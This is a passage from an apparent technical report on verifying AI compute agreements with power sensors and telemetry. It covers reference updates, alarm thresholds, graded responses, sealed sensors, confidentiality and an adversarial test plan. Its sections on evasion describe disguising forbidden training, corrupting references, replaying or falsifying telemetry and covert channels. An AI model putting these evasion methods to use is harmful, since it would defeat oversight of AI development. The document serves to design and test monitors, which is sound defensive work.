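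This requires a reliable temperature reading and enough recordings to learn the relationship, which can differ between machines that look alike. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that hotter GPUs computed more slowly in an air-cooled cluster, but found no such link in a water-cooled one. In another comparison, processors in one group of servers ran about 10 °C hotter than identical processors in another group but performed slightly better, and the researchers could not explain why. Some harmless differences will remain unexplained, so a monitor needs to learn them from recordings.

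### Updating a reference without absorbing tampering

Some changes are permanent. After a technician replaces a memory module or a fan, the old reference may flag the machine for the rest of its life, so the owner has to record a new one. The danger is that the new recording will also include anything else that changed during the repair. A careful update could go as follows:

1. **Test against the old reference before the repair.** If the machine already fails, investigate first.
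2. **Control the repair.** A second person watches, and both record which parts went in and out.
3. **Compare the new reading with the old one.** The difference should resemble the change on other machines that received the same part. A new fan should not alter the impedance of the memory's power supply.
4. **Record under several conditions and keep the old reference.** Investigators may need it later.

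Ageing is harder to handle because it doesn't happen at a specific time. Staat and colleagues suggest renewing the reference gradually, but say someone first needs to study the attacks this would allow.

A monitor that keeps updating its reference can miss a slow change. Suppose its threshold is 5, and each day the reference moves 10% of the way towards the latest reading. If the reading changes by 0.4 a day, its distance from the reference grows to 4 and stays there. The monitor never raises an alarm, although the reading has moved by 40 after 100 days. A second check against the original reference, with a wider threshold of 15, would detect the change after 38 days. The wider threshold has to allow for real ageing, which few of these studies lasted long enough to measure.

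Reducing false alarms can make a reference easier to corrupt. With Kimpson's threshold set so that 5% of permitted windows exceed it, hiding the hardest co-location run took 18 bad windows in the training data. At 1%, which should produce fewer false alarms, it took four, or 20 seconds of data. The 1% threshold depends on the few most unusual windows, so a handful of bad ones can determine it. Inspectors could calculate the threshold separately for each recording session and look closely at any session that raises it sharply.

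### A graded response

Since most flags are false, the response should start with cheap steps and become more disruptive only as the evidence grows.

| Step | Cost if the machine is untampered | How the step can fail if it is a tampered one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Minutes | A removed probe or finished program leaves no signal |
| Run a known workload | Ten minutes or more of computing time | A dormant alteration may not react |
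| Compare similar machines | Some staff time | An alteration in the whole batch looks normal |
| Inspect physically | Hours offline, and perhaps a new reference | An inspector cannot see inside a chip |
| Isolate the machine | Lost capacity and interrupted jobs | Data may already have left |
| Erase the keys | An outage, or permanent data loss without a backup | The intruder may already have the keys |

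Running a known workload removes the uncertainty about what the machine is doing. Ujeniya and colleagues run the same compiled programs on every server of their clusters every two weeks, each for at least ten minutes, and log power, clock frequency and temperature. They designed these tests to find faults and slowdowns, but the tests would also suit a tamper check. A single ten-minute program every two weeks takes 0.05% of a machine's time. Their software also records the state of each server before the test, which makes it easier to find an update that changed the results.

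Testing every machine shows whether a change affects the whole fleet or one server. However, a machine's own history is usually a better reference than its neighbours. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, performance varied by less than 1% within a single component but by up to 5% between components of the same type. A 3% change would therefore be noticeable against a server's own record but hard to distinguish from normal differences between servers.

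The spread can be much larger. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports that the performance of GPUs of the same model varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, at five large computing centres. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. Part of the spread comes from a GPU's position in the server. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found lasting temperature differences between front and rear GPUs, and the hotter ones reduced their clock speed more often. *Lit Silicon* (2025) also describes hotter GPUs falling behind cooler ones in the same server. An owner should therefore compare a GPU with those in the same position in other servers.

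Repeating the measurement and running a known workload before physical inspection can save a lot of work. Suppose one server in a fleet of 10,000 has been tampered with, and the first test flags it along with 100 others. If half of the false flags recur when the owner repeats the measurement, 50 untampered servers remain. Running a known workload on these, with an independent false-positive rate of 5%, leaves two or three. At four hours per server, physical inspection then takes about 14 hours instead of 404. But if the repeat and the workload each detect the tampered server 95% of the time, the chance that it reaches inspection falls from 99% to 89%.

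How much evidence a step requires depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If acting on an untampered machine costs C, and acting on a tampered one prevents a loss of M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of tampering is higher than

C / (C + M)

If isolating a machine costs $5,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of tampering is above 0.5%. A single flag with a 1% chance of being right is therefore enough, and the owner should isolate the machine before inspecting it. If erasing the keys costs $200,000 and would prevent the same loss, the threshold is 17%, and the owner should wait for a second, independent test. The cost of isolation also depends on timing. Removing one server can stop a training run on 10,000 GPUs, and a ten-minute stop wastes about 1,700 GPU-hours.

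Devices that hold encryption keys often have to erase them automatically when an alarm goes off, because an intruder may need only minutes to extract them. The false-positive rate therefore has to be extremely low. Staat and colleagues warn that a threshold set too low can shut systems down needlessly or make devices permanently unusable. With their radio monitor, even a false-positive rate of one in a million readings would make 10,000 servers erase their keys about 346 times a day. Keeping false erasures below one a year across the fleet would require a rate below one in 100 billion. Ten days of continuous readings from one server without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about one in 115,000. Automatic erasure is therefore hard to justify for a whole fleet unless a second sensor with a different weakness also has to detect tampering and the owner can restore the keys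 from a backup.

A verifier of an AI agreement has fewer options because it does not own the machines. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself show a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. If remote checks do not settle the matter, the verifier can ask to visit. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But visits are scarce, so few false alarms can be left for them to resolve. If an agreement allowed ten visits a month for a site with 10,000 GPUs, the remote checks could leave at most one false alarm per 720,000 GPU-hours.

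## Protecting the sensors and testing the monitor against an adversary

Heat, dust and software updates cause errors by accident, but an adversary can study the monitor and look for a way to keep it from raising an alarm. Detection rates from tests without an adversary may therefore be far higher than the monitor would achieve against one.

### Five kinds of evasion

It helps to sort evasion by the part of the monitoring scheme that it attacks, because each part needs a different defence.

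| Kind of evasion | Part attacked | One measured result | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal stays below the noise | Precision of the measurement | Kimpson and colleagues fitted hidden work equal to 41% of an A100's declared capacity within the uncertainty of its energy use | Better knowledge of the declared work |
| The alteration stays dormant | Timing of the measurement | Nguyen and colleagues' test of ordinary emissions detected 15% of dormant-Trojan measurements and 70% of active ones | Signals that need no activity from the alteration, such as impedance |
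| The activity resembles permitted work | The score | Rahman and Tajdari detected 42.6% of one form of disguised training | A shorter list of permitted work |
| The reference is corrupted | Reference and threshold | In Kimpson's test, 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings hid the hardest run completely | Witnessed recordings and positive controls |
| The sensor's reading is falsified | Sensor and data link | Shaygan Tabar and colleagues calculated that injected radio signals would hide fewer than 10% of needles at the best frequencies | An independent, sealed sensor |

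Very small Trojans belong in the first row. A more precise sensor might reveal them, but it would not help against a corrupted reference or a falsified reading.

A corrupted reference is hard to guard against because the verifier has to record it on the operator's machines. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. A classifier trained elsewhere could screen recordings an operator offers as permitted work, but the one Gargiulo and Kulp trained on disguises would have rejected Kimpson's honest prefill recordings.

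### Programs written to evade power monitors

Malicious programs can imitate the power draw of legitimate ones, but this slows them down. Wei, Aysu and colleagues, in *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive Micro-Architectural Attacks in Embedded Systems* (2019), measured by how much. They used a small Linux board whose power sensor gave 200 readings a second, and trained their detectors only on legitimate programs, such as face detection and video encoding. They then ran three kinds of attack:

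- a covert channel, in which two programs that should be isolated pass data by competing for shared hardware
- Spectre, which tricks a processor into revealing data while it works ahead on a guess
- rowhammer, which accesses memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows

The three attacks, when undisguised, were easy to detect while a face-detection program was running, with false-positive rates below 1% at a detection rate of 99%. They were harder to detect while a robot-navigation program was running. With one of the detectors, the AUC for one covert channel fell to 91.8%.

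The researchers then rewrote the attacks to imitate face detection.

| Attack | Speed without disguise | Speed with disguise | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | 7,574 bits a second | 209 bits a second | Rises from 0.03 to 1.2 seconds |
| Spectre | 7.13 bits a second | 1 bit a second | Rises from 36 seconds to about 4 minutes |
| Rowhammer | Works | Fails | Not applicable |

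Rowhammer failed because it needs fast, uninterrupted memory access for much longer than the 5 milliseconds between power readings. Slowing it down enough to imitate another program stopped it from flipping bits.

The covert channel became 36 times slower. This hardly matters to someone stealing a key, which now takes a second instead of a fraction of one, but stealing a gigabyte of data now takes almost 15 months instead of 12 days. Whether a slowdown is good enough therefore depends on what an attacker would want from the machine.

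An attacker who exploited the weaknesses of a particular detector might also lose less speed than in these results, because Wei and colleagues used a general method of imitation. A faster sensor, however, would leave less time for imitation between readings.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* provides the best newer evidence on attackers who know the detector. In the last of its five rounds, the people designing the disguises could inspect the previous round's classifier, which then detected the most successful disguise only 6% of the time. Retraining the classifier on these disguises raised its detection of them to 100%. When the researchers left one disguise out of the retraining, the new classifier detected it 43–87% of the time. Each published improvement to a detector may therefore work only until an attacker studies the new version.

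### Why an operator can falsify telemetry

A power reading from an accelerator card passes through the card's firmware, a driver, a monitoring program and a network before it reaches the verifier. The operator normally controls most of this path and can falsify the reading.

The operator could invent readings, although they might look unnatural. A replay is harder to catch. If the operator records the readings from a day of permitted work and sends them again while the GPU does something else, every reading is genuine and passes any statistical test. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can solve this.

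Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that their method would need:

1. **A protected way to read the sensor.** Software under the operator's control must not be able to change the value first.
2. **Signed messages.** The chip signs each reading with a secret key stored in hardware. To prevent replays, the verifier sends a fresh random number that the signed reply has to include, so an old recording contains the wrong number.
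3. **Verified monitoring software.** Otherwise, the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

According to Kimpson and colleagues, the protected reading path and the verified firmware do not exist yet. NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data traffic, but NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) therefore considers them the cheapest basis for metering computation on the chip, but the weakest against an adversary.

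The objection to telemetry is that an adversary could control the path the readings travel, but none of these studies measured how well forged readings would work. A separate power meter would make forgery harder. If a card reports a steady 150 watts while the meter shows the server's power rising by 500 watts, either another component is drawing the extra power or at least one of the readings is wrong.

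### What an independent sensor needs

The verifier should own the sensor, or at least be able to check who made it and how. The operator may then suspect that the sensor spies on the data centre or could sabotage it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that all parties use the same simple, open design. The operator could scan the sensors and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.

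The probe, its cable and the digitiser need a sealed mounting. Otherwise, someone could shift or disconnect the probe without leaving a trace. The seal cannot show whether power reaches the hardware another way, so inspectors must also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The RAND paper suggests comparing the measured power with the heat and the cooling equipment as a rough check.

Inspectors do not have to open every sensor. MIRI gives the probability that a random sample of n devices includes at least one altered device as

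1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the altered share. If someone has altered 10% of the sensors, inspecting 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that an inspection always reveals the alteration. If it does so only half the time, the inspectors need to check 59.

Each reading needs a signature and a fresh random number, as with telemetry, and the sensor should sign the reading inside its sealed housing. The signature shows only which device sent the reading, not whether the current in the cable was the GPU's or whether someone held a magnet coil next to the probe.

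A calibration check can reveal some of these problems. For example, the verifier could build a small load into the sealed housing that draws an extra amp and switches on and off 1,000 times a second. Kimpson's probe gives 50 millivolts per amp, so the recording should show a 50-millivolt swing. If the swing is only 40 millivolts, the probe may have moved or drifted. The load has to switch because this type of probe does not respond to a steady current. The check should start at unpredictable times, so that nobody can behave well only while it runs.

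The monitor must treat missing data as an alarm. If it ignores gaps, the operator has an incentive to create them. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, losing 1% of a month's readings leaves 72,000 GPU-hours unobserved, so an agreement should limit the total missing time as well as the length of each gap. A faint test signal that is always present helps distinguish an idle GPU from a disconnected probe.

### How ready proposals judge these sensors to be

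The RAND paper treats sensors outside the chip as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The others are security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The sensors would help the verifier check that declared work accounts for nearly all the computing time. One option is to use power meters to count the hours in which chips were active, then compare that number with

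chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the work achieves. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁴ operations on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. The declared work should then take about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 700,000 active chip-hours, 144,000 are unexplained. But an honest operator whose software achieved only 40% utilisation would have needed 694,000, which would explain almost the whole gap. The paper reports that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so the verifier needs a good estimate for each kind of work. The verifier also needs another way to confirm that the declared work took place, such as repeating random parts of it on trusted computers.

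Precise accounting might require one sensor per chip, and NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

| Source | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Classifying work from power is "likely difficult" against a state, but may be feasible with temporary access to its code |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | An operator could probably get around the sensors until research makes substantial progress |
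| Ansari, April 2026 | Power monitoring is ready for coarse detection; recognising AI work needs further engineering but no fundamental research |
| MIRI, May 2026 | Parties to an agreement should build a prototype of the proposed shielding and sensors and have experts attack it |

Ansari also wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. Such rates now exist for telemetry from nine GPU models, current measurements from one H200 and a simulated data centre. They make the classifier's performance clearer, but the sealed, authenticated sensor is still only a proposal. I therefore think power monitoring is ready for pilot projects but not for an agreement between states that distrust each other.

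Perfect protection may be unnecessary. Ansari argues for tamper-evident equipment, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can withstand a determined state forever. MIRI assumes an operator who wants to stay in the agreement and therefore must avoid being caught even once. If each violation independently has a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of 20 violations is 88%. That risk deters an operator only if the verifier can prove the violation, which an alarm alone does not do.

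### Keeping the recordings confidential

Recordings that reveal forbidden work can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Some language models activate only a few specialised parts for each token, and other researchers reconstructed users' text from which parts were active. So an operator has good reason to refuse a sensor that records everything, and an owner who monitors their own machines should protect the recordings as carefully as encryption keys.

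Shielding protects these secrets but can also block the signals the monitor measures. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, power filters and deliberate radio noise around groups of racks to stop hidden data from bypassing the monitored network cables. The proposal allows a leak of a few kilobits a second, because copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1–0.5% as much as the racks.

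The maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the signal power and N the noise power. In a 10 kHz band with equal signal and noise, C is 10,000 bits a second. If the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, C falls to 144. An antenna outside the enclosure would suffer from the same noise.

MIRI proposes putting the verifier's sensors inside the shielding. The verifier also generates the noise, so the sensors can subtract it. Ordinary radios have reduced known noise by 39 decibels this way, a factor of almost 8,000. The verifier could also switch the noise off for brief, unpredictable moments to listen.

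Power filters are less of a problem for a monitor, because typical ones let through frequencies up to the kilohertz range. The phases of training differ most below 200 Hz, so much of that pattern should pass through the filter. But an operator could use the same frequencies to send hidden data. MIRI would also add noise to the power cables, which would interfere with any meter that cannot subtract it.

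The verifier can also limit what leaves the site. The table gives the maximum amount of data per sensor per day, without signatures or compression.

| What leaves the site | Data per day |
|---|---|
| Full recording, 199,808 16-bit samples a second | 35 GB |
| 25 summary numbers every five seconds, 32 bits each | 1.7 MB |
| Two 16-bit power readings a second | 350 kB |
| One yes-or-no answer every five seconds | 2.2 kB |

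**Low sampling rates** are the simplest of these protections, and they reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate at 39,000 samples a second. But that rate preserves frequencies up to almost 20 kHz, about the frequency range of the mobile phone that Genkin and colleagues used to extract encryption keys from the sound of a laptop. A much lower rate would protect secrets better but would give disguised programs more time to act between readings. The sensor also needs an analogue filter to prevent aliasing, which an operator can inspect more easily than a limit set in software.

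**On-site processing** makes the fast signal available for detection without sending it off site. Both sides have to trust the computer that analyses it. The RAND paper suggests that the verifier supply and secure the computer while the operator controls its connections and supervises its use. Inspectors could read the logs on site with the operator present, as they do at nuclear facilities. If the computer deletes the raw signal immediately, nobody can re-examine a disputed alarm. A compromise would be to store the signal for a few weeks, encrypted so that both parties are needed to decrypt it.

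**Restricted outputs** reduce the leak further, but even a small output can reveal secrets. One yes-or-no answer every five seconds adds up to 17,280 bits a day, enough for four 4,096-bit keys if a rigged device encodes them in its alarms. To guard against this, the operator can run an identical copy of the analysis software on the same signal and check that the answers match. A single answer per day would leak less but slow the response.

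For an agreement between rivals, it seems best to combine a sensor that has a fixed analogue filter with on-site analysis and a daily result that the operator can reproduce. The verifier gives up remote access to the raw signal, but would need it only after an alarm.

### A test plan for a buyer or auditor

The plan below is for a monitor that looks for forbidden work. For a monitor that looks for physical tampering, the tester would use new implants, probes and openings instead of new disguises.

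1. **Fix the false-alarm rate first.** The buyer decides how many alarms staff can investigate and sets the threshold before the test. All detection rates should use that threshold. The tester should also move it slightly to see whether the results change. In Kimpson's comparison, one classifier gave 98.8% of the permitted threshold recordings a score of exactly zero, so the threshold was zero too. A vote for "training" from just one of its 500 trees was then enough to flag any window that it recognised as AI work.

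2. **Use unseen devices.** No recording from a test machine may appear in the training data. Rahman and Tajdari show how much this can matter. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre models. One trained on eight GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, though without disguises. The test should include several machines of each model, since machines of one model also differ.

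3. **Use unseen days and permitted workloads.** The test should cover hot and cold days, software updates and busy and quiet periods. New permitted programs are as important as new attacks. Kimpson's signature check flagged every window of declared prefill when the reference did not include it, which a test of attacks alone would not have revealed.

4. **Hold back whole families of disguise.** The report should give the worst result as well as the average. Kimpson's classifier detected every window of most disguises it had not seen, but only 76% in the weakest run with irregular timing.

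5. **Let an informed adversary attack it.** A separate team gets the detector's code, reference and threshold, a copy of the hardware and a fixed amount of time. The developers must not change the detector during the attack. If they improve it afterwards, the team has to try again with new disguises, because success against the old ones proves very little.

6. **Test the sensor and its data link.** With the owner's permission, testers disconnect the sensor, shift it, interrupt its power and replay an old recording. Each should raise an alarm within an agreed time.

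7. **Stage positive controls, then keep staging them.** To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate for a certain violation is at least 90%, the monitor has to detect 29 independent controls in a row. Some controls should closely resemble permitted work, as Kimpson recommends. Later controls should come without warning. This is difficult under an agreement, because the operator runs the machines and may recognise the control program.

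8. **Measure what evasion costs.** For each disguise, the tester records the lost speed, the extra computation and any loss in the quality of the result. The detection rate should refer to the whole violation and not just one window. Suppose a disguise triples the length of a 30-day training run, and the monitor has an independent 2% chance of detecting it each day. The chance that the run finishes undetected falls from 55% to 16%. If the disguise hides the same run equally well every day, the days are not independent, and the extra time may add almost no risk. The testers therefore need to let some disguised runs continue for days, even after the monitor has missed the first few hours.
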